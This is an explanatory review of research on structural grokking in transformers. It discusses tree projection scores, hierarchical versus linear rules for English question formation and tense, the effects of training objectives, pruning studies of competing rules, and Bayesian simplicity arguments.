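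On COGS, the tree score, F1 and compositional accuracy all rise during training. Any two quantities that rise together will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. The comparison may also put in-distribution accuracy at a slight disadvantage, because it cannot go above 100%. Near that ceiling, its small changes are mostly noise, while a tree score can keep rising along with compositional accuracy. Murty and colleagues report that all the correlations are statistically significant, but the 500 checkpoints come from five training runs, so they are far from independent observations.

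The GeoQuery result is harder to explain by a shared upward trend, because the four-layer GeoQuery encoder is the one whose tree score did not rise. A third factor could still be responsible. For example, overfitting to only 434 training examples might lower both the tree score and compositional accuracy. To test whether tree-likeness itself affects generalisation, researchers would have to change it deliberately and measure the effect.

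### Encoders that learned only to fill in missing words

In all the experiments so far, the encoders learned from inputs paired with correct outputs. Those outputs carry information about structure. To produce the right logical form for "a cookie was blessed", for example, the model has to identify the cookie as the thing blessed. Pre-training on ordinary text provides no such outputs, so Murty and colleagues also trained encoders on the COGS and GeoQuery inputs alone. They hid 15% of the words and trained the encoder, with a small network on top, to restore them. BERT was pre-trained with much the same objective, on vastly more text.

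None of the five encoders came to match the reference parses. According to a figure caption, only two became more tree-like, but according to the main text, the tree score rose in all the GeoQuery encoders and in the two-layer COGS encoder, which makes three if there were again two GeoQuery encoders.

This is the paper's closest experiment to pre-training, so it matters whether the small datasets explain the result, as Murty and colleagues suggest. That explanation seems right for GeoQuery, since 434 questions are probably too few for a network to learn English syntax. It is less convincing for COGS. According to the main text, the four- and six-layer COGS encoders did not become more tree-like when trained to restore hidden words, but encoders of the same depth did when trained to produce logical forms for sentences from the same dataset. So the amount of text can't be the whole explanation,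 and the logical forms must have contributed something. Perhaps the neighbouring words are usually enough to guess a hidden word in a short artificial sentence, so computing a tree would help the encoder little.

Far more text might still make up for the missing outputs. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) gives some reason to think so. It extracts parse trees from masked language models, which are pre-trained to fill in hidden words. The method alters a sentence in ways modelled on linguists' tests for constituents, then scores each span by how much the model's vectors change. This suggests that learning to fill in words can produce vectors that reflect constituents when there is plenty of text. But because the method uses linguists' knowledge of constituents, it is weaker evidence than a tree projection would be that the model builds its vectors along a tree.

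### Later uses of tree projection

Murty and colleagues used tree scores again in their structural grokking study, but only on small models. No published study appears to have computed tree projections for a large pre-trained model.

Little and Ravoson's *BabyLM Challenge*, a Stanford student project that Murty co-advised, trained two language models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 10 million words of ordinary text, including film subtitles, children's books and Wikipedia. The models had 72 million and 117 million parameters. The tree score rose during training as the baseline model got better at predicting words. This is the only direct sign that the trend extends beyond artificial grammars and narrow tasks. It is fairly weak because the models process text from left to right, which distorts the score in the ways described earlier, and because the project did not compare the trees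 with reference parses.

Little and Ravoson also tried to make the model more tree-like by adding a penalty whenever its best way of splitting a sentence did not beat a random split by a set margin. A strong penalty raised the tree score considerably but made the model much worse. It never scored above 54% on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, compared with 69% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. When they started with a weak penalty and increased it later, the model did better but still fell short of the ordinary one.

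At face value, this counts against the idea that a higher tree score causes better generalisation. But computing the penalty was so slow that they cut sentences to ten words, used at most 50 sentences at a time, and stopped runs once performance seemed to be getting worse. The penalty also rewarded the model for favouring whichever tree it already preferred, whether or not that tree was the correct parse, and McCoy and colleagues had shown that networks built on the wrong trees generalise badly.

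Nandi and colleagues did supply correct parses with their penalty. As a control, they trained another model from scratch in the same way but with random parses, which helps to separate the effect of correct trees from the effect of any trees. Random parses didn't help on the suite of grammar tests where correct parses had added 8.1 points, but they added 1.2 points on the other suite, nearly half the gain from correct parses. Nandi and colleagues suspect that this second suite is less sensitive because it compares probabilities for whole sentences. These results are better evidence than the checkpoint correlations that tree structure can improve generalisation, provided the trees are mostly right, but they don't show that tree structure is why ordinary transformers generalise well.

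Nandi and colleagues also recovered trees from each layer of the model they had trained with correct parses. They had applied the penalty to two of the eight attention heads at layer 12. In those heads, the trees were close to random at layer 1, matched the parses increasingly well up to layer 12, and were close to random again by layer 16. They infer that the model first builds syntactic vectors and then uses them to predict the next word in a way that no longer follows the syntax. If an ordinary pre-trained model does something similar, a tree score computed from its final layer, as in the original method, could miss the tree.

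## What is structural grokking?

Structural grokking is a transformer's shift from a linear rule to a hierarchical one long after its accuracy on familiar sentence types has levelled off. Murty and colleagues reported it in 2023, then asked whether the models that made this shift were also the most tree-like. They took their main test from McCoy and colleagues. The training data in that test fit both rules.

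### Sentences that fit both rules

The test has two versions, question formation and tense inflection. These examples come from two papers that later used the same datasets, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024).

| Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | The same |
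| Generalisation set: My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |
| Training: My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | The same |
| Generalisation set: My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

To apply the hierarchical rule to the second walrus sentence, a model has to treat "my walrus who doesn't sing" as one constituent, the subject, and skip the auxiliary inside it. In the last zebra sentence, the noun nearest the verb is "peacocks", but the head of the subject is "zebra".

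A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the generalisation set, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. A model that chose between the two rules' answers at random would score about 50%, so a score near zero is evidence that the model consistently follows the linear rule.

In half of the 100,000 training pairs for each task, a marker in the input signals that the model should copy the sentence rather than transform it. The copied sentences include ones like "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", so the model sees this sentence type during training, but never its question form. In the tense task, the copied sentences are in the past tense, where a verb like "smiled" has the same form with a singular or plural subject.

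The data are therefore ambiguous about the rule for forming questions, but they do show that the language has hierarchical structure. McCoy and colleagues pointed out that the auxiliaries in the question data agree with their subjects. In "my walrus by the yaks does read", "does" agrees with "walrus" although "yaks" is closer. Qin and colleagues found that none of 50 models learned the hierarchical question rule without the copying examples. A model that passes the test may therefore have extended a pattern from the copied sentences to questions, rather than relied on a preference for hierarchy that it had before training.

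### The verdict before 2023

Among the networks that McCoy and colleagues tested, only the tree-structured ones with correct parses generalised hierarchically on both tasks. On the question task, two of the nine sequential designs moved the main auxiliary more often than not, with median scores of 0.78 and 0.64. But every sequential design that had learned the tense task followed the linear rule on it, scoring between 0.00 and 0.04. The question results alone might have suggested that those two designs favour hierarchical rules in general.

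The successful network used the tree both to read the input and to write the output. A network that used the tree only to read the input scored 0.13 on questions. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation about syntax might require a network with built-in syntactic structure.

Transformers seemed to fit this conclusion. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained three-layer transformers with one part to process the input and another to produce the output. Their median score on questions over ten runs was 0.03%, the lowest of any design tested, and the scores were almost identical across runs. One type of sequential network reached 32.9%. On tense, the transformers again followed the linear rule.

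Petty and Frank added two tasks. The first was to negate a sentence. In "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", the hierarchical rule puts "not" in the main clause ("the bird will not sing"), while the linear rule puts it before the first main verb ("the cat will not swim"). The transformers almost never placed "not" correctly. The second task was to work out whom "himself" refers to in sentences like "the boy by the king sees himself". The transformers overwhelmingly chose the nearest noun, interpreting the sentence to mean that the boy sees the king.

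These transformers performed best of all the networks on new sentences of the familiar types. Petty and Frank inferred that large transformers succeed on grammar tests mainly because of their huge training sets, not because their design favors hierarchy.

### Training long after the plateau

Petty and Frank used early stopping, the common practice of ending a run when results on held-out examples of the familiar types stop improving. Murty and colleagues trained past that point. They used left-to-right language models of two to ten layers, with ten seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its initial weights) for each depth. Each run on questions or tense lasted 300,000 steps of eight examples, or 24 passes through the training data. They also trained models for 400,000 steps on nested brackets, where the model must close the most recently opened bracket with one of the same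 type.

The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, was flat from about 10,000 steps and equal across depths. Accuracy on the generalisation set rose long after accuracy on familiar types had levelled off. Murty and colleagues state the averages only as upper limits:

| Task | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after the full run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question formation | Below 40% | Below 90% |
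| Tense inflection | Below 50% | Below 80% |

They give no such averages for the nested brackets, though they report late improvement there as well.

These figures show that transformers do not always generalise linearly. But the improvement is less extreme than the word "grokking" may suggest. In Power and colleagues' arithmetic example, the network needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalise as to learn its training equations. Here the whole run is only about thirty times as long as the training loss took to level off. The averages at early stopping are also well above zero, so the models had not all settled on the linear rule by then. Some runs may already have been changing, or individual models may have followed different rules on different sentences.

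Ahuja and colleagues found the same delay when they repeated the experiment with five seeds per task. Their models averaged roughly 75% on both the question and tense tasks, but some seeds reached 100% while others did much worse.

Longer training can't fully explain the disagreement with Petty and Frank, though. Murty and colleagues also used deeper models and trained them to predict every word of the input and output, whereas Petty and Frank trained theirs only to produce the output. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers like Petty and Frank's for 300,000 steps too, and these still did badly on questions, so the training objective probably accounts for much of the difference.

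### Neither too shallow nor too deep

Murty and colleagues counted, for each depth, how many of the ten seeds passed 80% on the generalisation set. The count rose and then fell as depth increased. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow models failed. Very deep models also failed, even though more layers give a transformer more successive steps in which to combine words. Later studies that adopted Murty and colleagues' settings used six layers for questions and four for tense.

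This pattern is unusual because all the depths learned the training data equally well, so training loss gave no reason to prefer six layers to two or ten. The pattern may also help explain why Petty and Frank's three-layer transformers had failed earlier.

The shallow and deep models could fail for different reasons. A two-layer model may not have enough successive steps to work out which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. A ten-layer model can compute anything a six-layer one can, provided the extra layers leave the vectors unchanged, so its failure must come from training. It might have succeeded with more training steps or a different learning rate. The inverted U therefore describes results within a fixed training budget, and with only ten seeds per depth, small differences between neighbouring depths could be due to chance.

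### Which internal measure picks out the best depth?

If training loss can't distinguish the depths that generalise from those that don't, something inside the models might. Murty and colleagues compared three candidates at regular intervals during training:

- Weight norm is the overall size of the model's weights. Earlier work had linked it to grokking on arithmetic.
- Attention sparsity is the degree to which each word concentrates its attention on a few other words instead of spreading it out.
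- The tree score comes from their own tree projection method.

Weight norm and attention sparsity increased in all the models. Both ended highest in the shallow models, which never generalised hierarchically, so neither measure could identify the best depth. The tree score also rose in all the models, but it was highest at the depth that generalised best, on both the question and tense tasks.

This is the closest link yet between tree-like computation and hierarchical behaviour in transformers, but it rests on few comparisons. For each task, Murty and colleagues plotted three models: the shallowest, the deepest with any successful run, and the one that generalised best. A measure unrelated to generalisation would be highest for the best of the three depths on both tasks one time in nine, and they tried three measures, which raises the odds that at least one would match by chance.

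The tree score is also hard to compare between models whose vectors differ in spread, which may happen when the models have different depths. The left-to-right mask also distorts the score.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) says the tree score predicts "whether and when a model will grok" much better than weight norm does. That goes beyond the evidence, since Murty and colleagues showed that the score could identify the best depth. The score would have to rise before accuracy on the generalisation set does to predict when a model will grok. It would also have to distinguish successful from unsuccessful seeds of the same depth to predict whether a model will grok.

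### Good trees in models that fail

Murty and colleagues also compared each model's tree projections with the reference parses. All the models, including those that failed the generalisation test, had trees close to the correct ones. McCoy and colleagues had found that a tree-structured network needs the correct trees to generalise hierarchically. Roughly correct trees are apparently not enough for a transformer to do so.

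Murty and colleagues prefer the interpretation that all the transformers find the right trees, but only some follow them closely enough to generalise well. This would explain why the tree score identified the best depth while the match with the parses did not. But the support is only indirect, because the score measures how strongly a model favours one tree, not how closely it follows that tree.

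Another possibility is that the failing models' trees were wrong in the places that matter most. Suppose a model has a purely right-branching tree. For "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a natural reference parse has seven constituents, leaving aside single words and the whole sentence:

```
[[my walrus] [does [move [the [dogs [that [do wait]]]]]]]
```

The right-branching tree contains six of these and misses only "my walrus". But for the sentence type in the generalisation set, a parse of the same style is

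```
[[my [walrus [who [doesn't sing]]]] [does move]]
```

and the right-branching tree contains only one of its five constituents, "does move". It misses the subject, the constituent that the model needs in order to find the main auxiliary. A model could thus match the parses well on average while grouping words wrongly in exactly the sentences that separate the two rules. To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would have to report how often the failing models' trees contain the full subject of sentences like "my walrus who doesn't sing does move".

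### How it differs from classic grokking

In classic grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and later learns a rule. Qin and colleagues describe structural grokking as a shift from one general rule to another. Murty and colleagues describe it as a shift from "memorization" to generalisation, but they use "memorization" for any model that does well on familiar sentence types and badly on unfamiliar ones.

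A researcher can detect classic grokking with an ordinary held-out set, but not structural grokking, because both rules give the right answers on familiar sentence types. To detect structural grokking, the researcher has to think of both rules in advance and build a set of sentences on which they disagree.

The late improvement also means something different in the two cases. The network of Power and colleagues had to learn the one arithmetic operation that produced its data, and its memorised answers were no help on new equations. In the question task, the linear and hierarchical rules both fit all the training questions, and the hierarchical one counts as correct only because English follows it. A shift towards the hierarchical rule therefore shows which of the two rules the model ends up using after long training.

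One rule replaces another in the model's answers, but both can be present inside the model during training. Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules in partly trained models by switching off some attention heads and leaving the weights unchanged. After 15,000 steps, one model trained on the question task scored 30% on the generalisation set. Using only one subset of its heads, it scored 100% on that set. Using another, it scored 0% but still handled the familiar types perfectly. So the model contained a fairly clean version of each rule, even though its answers looked like an unreliable mixture of the two.

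They then repeated the search throughout training. They could find a subset that followed the linear rule from about 6,000 steps, and one that followed the hierarchical rule from about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both remained for most of the rest of training, even after the full model answered mainly by the hierarchical rule. They found nothing similar in networks with random weights, so choosing the heads is unlikely to have created the rules by itself.

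On this evidence, the model forms the hierarchical rule early, but the rule only comes to control the output much later. This may not hold for every transformer. In models with only one head per layer, the search on average found neither subset, although the full models scored about 70% on the generalisation set.

### What the test leaves open

The scoring is lenient. On questions, Murty and colleagues counted only the first word, so a model that began with "does" got credit for the walrus sentence whatever it wrote next. On tense, they counted only the inflection of the target verb. McCoy and colleagues started this practice because most of their networks cut sentences short or confused similar words. Even their best tree-structured network, which chose the right first word 99% of the time, got the full question right only 69% of the time. First-word accuracy is a reasonable measure of which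 auxiliary a model selects, but a model can score high without being able to form the whole question.

A high score also rules out only the linear rule the test was built around. The training data exclude some alternatives. For example, a model that always moved the last auxiliary would get the second walrus sentence right, but it would turn the first into "do my walrus does move the dogs that wait?". Other shortcuts are harder to exclude. Moving the first auxiliary that doesn't come directly after "who" or "that" works for both walrus sentences and fails only when a relative clause has its own subject, as in "my walrus who the dogs don't see does move". On tense, a model could get "my zebra behind the peacocks smiled" right by always making the verb agree with the first noun.

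All the language data in the study were English sentences from a small artificial grammar. The restriction to English now seems less serious, because Ahuja and colleagues saw the same delayed generalisation in German question formation, and their models did better on average in German than in English. Their German sentences also came from an artificial grammar.

Transformers trained on ordinary text have shown weaker results. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of text that contained no direct evidence for the rules it tested. The models did better than chance on question formation overall. But even with 100 million words, they stayed close to chance on sentences with object relative clauses, such as "the walrus that the dogs see".

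In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) applied the ambiguous-data design to verb agreement in Wikipedia text. They removed deeply nested sentences and those in which other nouns separate a subject from its verb, then trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the rest. The model preferred the grammatical sentence in 56% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they included such sentences in the first of two rounds of training, the figure rose to 61%.

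Neither result directly contradicts structural grokking. In the first round, Yamaguchi and colleagues' model made eight passes through its data, a third as many as Murty and colleagues' models, so training may have ended before a late change. But natural text has a far larger vocabulary and far more varied sentences than a 75-word grammar. Nobody has yet shown that a transformer trained on such text, with the decisive sentences removed, will shift to the hierarchical rule if training continues.

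## Why does next-word prediction favour the hierarchical rule?

Many of Murty and colleagues' transformers learned the hierarchical rule, but Petty and Frank's did not. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether the training objective explains this difference. They also searched partly trained models for both rules, and proposed that next-word prediction favours the hierarchical rule because that rule is part of a simpler description of the data.

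### Five training objectives

A training objective specifies what a network has to predict. The table shows what the network has to predict under five objectives for the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and the corresponding question.

| Objective | What the network predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Language modelling | Every word of the statement and the question, each from the words before it |
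| Sequence-to-sequence | Every word of the question, after a separate encoder has read the statement |
| Prefix language modelling | Every word of the question, using a single network for both sentences |
| Classification | Which of "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" begins the question |
| Cloze completion | The hidden word at each place in the question where an auxiliary could stand, or that the place is empty |

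Counting punctuation and the marker that asks for a question, the pair has 21 tokens, s1 to s21. A language model's loss covers all of them:

```
loss = − [ log p(s1) + log p(s2 | s1) + ... + log p(s21 | s1 ... s20) ]
```

Sequence-to-sequence and prefix language modelling keep only the last ten terms, which belong to the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared the objectives on five tasks. Three were English questions, German questions and tense. The fourth was to turn active sentences into passives, such as "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans" into "your orangutans were confused by the zebra upon the yak". The linear rule instead moves the second noun, "yak", to the front. The fifth, simple agreement, used only present-tense sentences, and the network had to continue "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" rather than "swim".

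Nearly all the networks reached close to 100% on familiar sentence types. On the generalisation sets, only language modelling did well on all five tasks. Over five seeds it averaged about 76% on English questions and close to 100% on German questions and passives. Prefix language modelling did well on passives and sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense, but both did much worse on other tasks.

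Ahuja and colleagues found the same contrast in a recurrent network, the kind of sequential network that McCoy and colleagues had tested. On English questions, it learned the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective. So the effect doesn't depend on self-attention. The result also casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that sequential networks need built-in syntactic structure, since the networks behind that conclusion were all trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

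### Is it really the loss on every word?

Prefix language modelling is the most informative comparison, because the network can be identical to a language model and differ only in which words count towards the loss. Ahuja and colleagues varied the network's depth, number of heads and vector length. The best average on English questions was 60%, with 12 layers. Three of the five seeds scored 100%, so the other two must have scored close to zero. With only five seeds, an average of 60% isn't clearly different from 76%. On German questions and passives, prefix language modelling matched language modelling in some settings, provided it also read the input from left to right. Computing the loss on every word therefore makes a network more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but isn't always necessary for learning it.

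The comparison with classification is harder to interpret because a classifier outputs a single label, so it can't train on the copying examples. Language models trained without those examples also did much worse on questions, so the classifier's failure on questions may come partly from not having them.

The copying examples suggest one way that predicting the input could help. To predict "does" in "my walrus by the yaks does read", a language model has to make the auxiliary agree with "walrus" rather than "yaks". A sequence-to-sequence network never has to do this, because it has already read "does" in the input and can copy it. The language model is therefore trained to find the subject, and it might later use this ability to form questions.

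This can't explain the results on tense or simple agreement, though, so something else must favour the hierarchical rule on those tasks. In the tense data, each training sentence that the model has to put into the present has either all singular or all plural nouns, so its verbs always agree with the nearest noun. Removing the copying examples also made little difference on the tense task.

The sequence-to-sequence networks' success on tense may also be misleading, because a network could score 100% on that task with the first-noun shortcut. When Ahuja and colleagues checked using tree projection, the tree score of a language model rose during training, while that of a sequence-to-sequence network stayed low. A simple probe could also recover each word's grammatical category, such as "singular noun", from the language model's final layer with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for the other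 network. The comparison is rough, because the two designs differ and the left-to-right mask distorts the tree score, but it suggests that transformers with similar accuracy can differ in how tree-like they are.

### How pruning finds two rules in one model

Ahuja and colleagues found evidence that a partly trained model contains both rules, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they chose which attention heads to keep.

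They attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's 48 heads, eight in each of its six layers. An open gate leaves a head's output unchanged and a closed gate removes it. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained the gates to minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty for each open gate. Gradient descent can't adjust an on-off switch, so during training each gate opened and closed at random, with a probability that could be changed gradually. By the end, every gate was fully open or fully closed.

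The three searches differed only in the examples that guided them. With all its heads, the model scored 30% on the generalisation set at 15,000 steps. The searches gave these results:

| What the search rewarded | Score of the remaining heads on the generalisation set |
| --- | --- |
| Right answers on the training data | 23% |
| Right answers on 100 examples from the generalisation set | 100% |
| Right answers on the training data and wrong ones on those 100 examples | 0% |

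The first search removed about 80% of the heads without harming performance on familiar sentence types. This search shows what a compressed version of the whole model does, while the other two searches show what different parts of the model can do.

The searches may have created the rules rather than found them in the network. There are about 280 trillion ways to open and close 48 gates, and two of the searches had access to answers from the generalisation set. The searches failed on random networks, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because random networks have none of the useful parts that a trained network might contain.

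In a second experiment, which is a better control, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. The full model then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, but the search found no linear subset in any of the 128 settings they tried. No subset scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four auxiliaries. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no subset that handled both the familiar sentences and the generalisation set. The search evidently can't extract just any rule a researcher chooses, even from a well-trained model.

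Heads that score 0% never choose the right auxiliary, but they may not always choose the first one, which the linear rule requires. On the tense task, Ahuja and colleagues rewarded the linear rule's answers instead of just penalising correct ones, and again found subsets of heads for both rules. That result is better evidence that the model contained the linear rule itself.

Models with four or 16 heads per layer also contained both subsets. Neither was found in models with one head per layer, which is puzzling because these models generalised better on average than the four-head models, which scored about 60%. The search may be too coarse to find the subsets. With one head in each of six layers, there are only 64 possible subsets, and if a single head contributed to both rules, no choice of whole heads could separate them.

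### Competing circuits in grokking

The idea that two solutions compete inside a network came from research on classic grokking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network to find the product of three numbers in a list of 40, each 1 or −1. The three were always in the same positions, but nothing in the input indicated which. The network, which had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, fitted its 1,000 training examples early and generalised suddenly much later.

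At each point in training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the network's predictions began to change. The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise, with a small, general solution replacing a large one that generalised badly. In five runs, the final number was always six or eight. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly just before the transition, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

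Even classic grokking can involve a shift from a partial rule to a better one, rather than from pure memorisation. Merrill and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular addition. Before it grokked, the model already got as many unseen sums right as can be solved by swapping the two numbers in a training sum. It had learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter before it learned to add.

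*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why a network would replace a solution that already fits its training data. Once the network's answers are right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that produces answers. One circuit is more efficient than another if it achieves the same confidence with smaller weights, and training gradually favours the more efficient one. If that circuit generalises but takes longer to learn than memorisation does, the result is grokking.

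A memorising circuit must store each new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general rule covers new examples without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and tested two consequences. When they continued training a grokked network on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. When the dataset was near the critical size, test accuracy rose late and only partly, reaching 83% in one example.

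Part of this account might apply to syntax. The subset of heads that follows the linear rule appears first, so the hierarchical rule takes longer to learn. But the argument about dataset size doesn't apply, because the linear rule gives the right answer on any number of new ambiguous sentences, and adding more wouldn't make it less efficient. The hierarchical rule might still be more efficient for some other reason, but Ahuja and colleagues did not measure this, and they say the cause of the delay remains unclear. The linear subset also stays in the model for most of the rest of training, whereas most of the neurons outside Merrill and colleagues' small solution fade.

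The two subsets may not be separate circuits. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for competing circuits in BERT, which is pre-trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on a dataset of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. A model can do well on this dataset by checking whether the two sentences share words, but this shortcut fails on pairs like "the doctor advised the president" and "the president advised the doctor". Accuracy on familiar examples levelled off early, while accuracy on some of these harder pairs rose much later, similar to structural grokking.

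Bhaskar and colleagues' results suggest that this late improvement didn't come from one small circuit displacing another. If it had, the subsets that generalise and those that don't should have few heads in common. But nine heads appeared in every subset they found, including those that didn't generalise at all, although chance would predict far fewer than one. Reproducing the model's behaviour should also have taken fewer components once it generalised, but reproducing its answers on the harder pairs took more components as it improved. Several of the nine heads attend to words that the two sentences share, yet removing the nine from the full model made it do much worse on the harder pairs.

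Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the shortcut and then adds heads that build on it. Something similar could happen in the question task, since the model has to find the auxiliaries before choosing one under either rule. The pruning experiments show that different sets of heads can implement different rules, but the heads for one rule may include many of the heads for the other.

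### Is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity can lead to the hierarchical rule because a language model has to account for whole sentences, not just the choice of auxiliary. A description based on phrases may be simpler overall, even if the linear rule (move the first auxiliary) is simpler than the hierarchical rule (move the main auxiliary) for any one choice.

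They tested this by comparing grammars for simple agreement, using a method that Perfors and colleagues had developed to study how children learn language. For a grammar G and data D, Bayes' rule gives

```
log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant
```

The first term on the right, the log prior, is higher for simpler grammars. In the version used here, each additional type of phrase halves one factor in the prior, and each additional rule for rewriting a phrase halves another. The second term, the log likelihood, is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. A grammar that also allows many sentences absent from the data must spread probability over them, so it fits less well. The posterior on the left combines simplicity and fit.

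Ahuja and colleagues wrote a context-free grammar for the hierarchical rule. Such a grammar can build a sentence from a singular noun phrase followed by a singular verb phrase, whatever else the noun phrase contains. They wrote a regular grammar for the linear rule, which produces a sentence from left to right. Each rule in the regular grammar adds one word and specifies the next state, which can record whether the latest noun was singular or plural. But a regular grammar can't define a noun phrase once and reuse it as subject and object, so it needs separate states for the two positions.

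The data were sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb" for "the walrus sings". In the larger pair of grammars, each could generate 180 types, including some with relative clauses. The training data were the 120 ambiguous types, which both grammars could generate. The context-free grammar needed 38 rules and the regular grammar 63. A smaller pair without relative clauses shared 12 types, and each grammar needed about 20 rules.

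The comparison also included two extreme grammars. The list grammar lists every sentence type in the data. The one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other.

| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
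| List | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

Values closer to zero are better. The list grammar fits best because it gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120 and gives none to other sentences (120 times the natural logarithm of 1/120 is −574). But it is so long that its posterior is the worst. The context-free grammar fits worse than the regular one by 23, but its simplicity improves its score by 252. With only 12 types, the sentences vary too little for phrase rules to make up for the length they add to the grammar, so the one-state grammar has the best posterior.

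Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences from each dataset. Those trained on the 120 types made the main verb agree with its subject close to 100% of the time on the generalisation set. Those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. The first group weren't simply using the first noun, because they scored substantially higher than the 33% that this shortcut gets on a stricter test, which requires every verb in the sentence to be right.

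The transformers preferred the hierarchical rule when the context-free grammar had the highest posterior probability, but not otherwise. This result holds across many settings of how strongly the prior penalises long grammars. But the evidence comes from one task and two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues call it a correlation. They don't claim that the transformers contain a grammar.

### How well does the simplicity argument hold up?

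The match on the 12-type data is weaker than it first appears. The one-state grammar can't make a verb agree with anything, even in familiar sentences, so it can't describe a transformer that has learned those sentences. Two-layer transformers trained on these data followed the linear rule almost every time, although the regular grammar has a lower posterior probability than both the context-free and one-state grammars. Only models deeper than four layers showed no preference between the linear and hierarchical rules.

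These grammars were written by hand, and the regular one may have been longer than necessary. Ahuja and colleagues ran a program that repeatedly merged symbols, choosing the merge that most improved the posterior at each step. On the 120 types, the context-free grammar's lead over the regular one shrank from 229 to 67. It still scored better, but most of its original lead came from unnecessary length in the regular grammar. The program never undoes a merge, so an even better regular grammar could exist.

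On the 12 types, merging helps the argument. After merging, the best grammar is a shortened version of the context-free one, with a log posterior of −155, and it generates both sentences that follow the linear rule and sentences that follow the hierarchical rule. This grammar describes a model with no preference between the two rules much better than the one-state grammar does.

The argument also depends on counting each sentence type only once. The 50,000 training sentences contain each of the 120 types about 400 times on average. Counting every occurrence would make the likelihood term about 400 times as large and leave the prior unchanged. After about 11 repetitions of each type, the original regular grammar would score better than the context-free one, because its slightly better fit would outweigh its extra length. At 400 repetitions, the list grammar would score better than both.

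Counting types is defensible, since a grammar describes which patterns a language allows rather than how often people use them. But the transformer's loss counts every sentence. A Bayesian learner that used the same prior and treated all 50,000 sentences as separate evidence would not choose the hierarchical grammar. The explanation therefore works only if something about transformers or their training makes repeated patterns count for much less, and the experiments don't identify what that is.

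The posterior also does not explain when structural grokking happens. It depends on the complete dataset, which stays the same throughout training, so it can at most indicate which rule the model should eventually learn. It does not explain why very deep models fail either, because the grammars and their posteriors are the same whatever the model's depth.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) applies a similar argument to in-context learning, where a transformer already trained on many random sequences must infer the pattern behind a new one from the input alone. In some sequences each symbol depends only on the one before it, and in others on several earlier symbols. A rule that uses more symbols can always fit a simple sequence too, but a Bayesian learner given a long enough sequence favours the simple rule when it is the true one and the complex rule when the data require it. The explanation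 assumes that training has made the transformer close to an ideal Bayesian learner, and that assumption is in doubt for the syntax experiments.

If more varied sentences favour the hierarchical grammar, a language model trained on Wikipedia should strongly prefer the hierarchical rule, even without the sentences that distinguish it from the linear one. But the model that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on such text did little better than guessing on artificial test sentences and scored only 61% on pairs from natural text. It had the same next-word objective as Ahuja and colleagues' language models. Although removing deeply nested sentences took away some of the variety that the simplicity argument relies on, predicting every word was not enough to produce a strong preference for the hierarchical rule.

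## What makes hierarchical generalisation reliable or unreliable?

A transformer trained to predict every word may still fail to learn the hierarchical rule, even on the artificial datasets where structural grokking was first found. Nandi and colleagues trained ordinary language models on the question and tense data for 500,000 steps, and the models averaged 42.1% and 47.2% on the generalisation sets. Two earlier studies reported much higher scores after fewer training steps.

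| | Murty and colleagues | Ahuja and colleagues | Nandi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers, questions | Best of 2 to 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Layers, tense | Best of 2 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Training steps | 300,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
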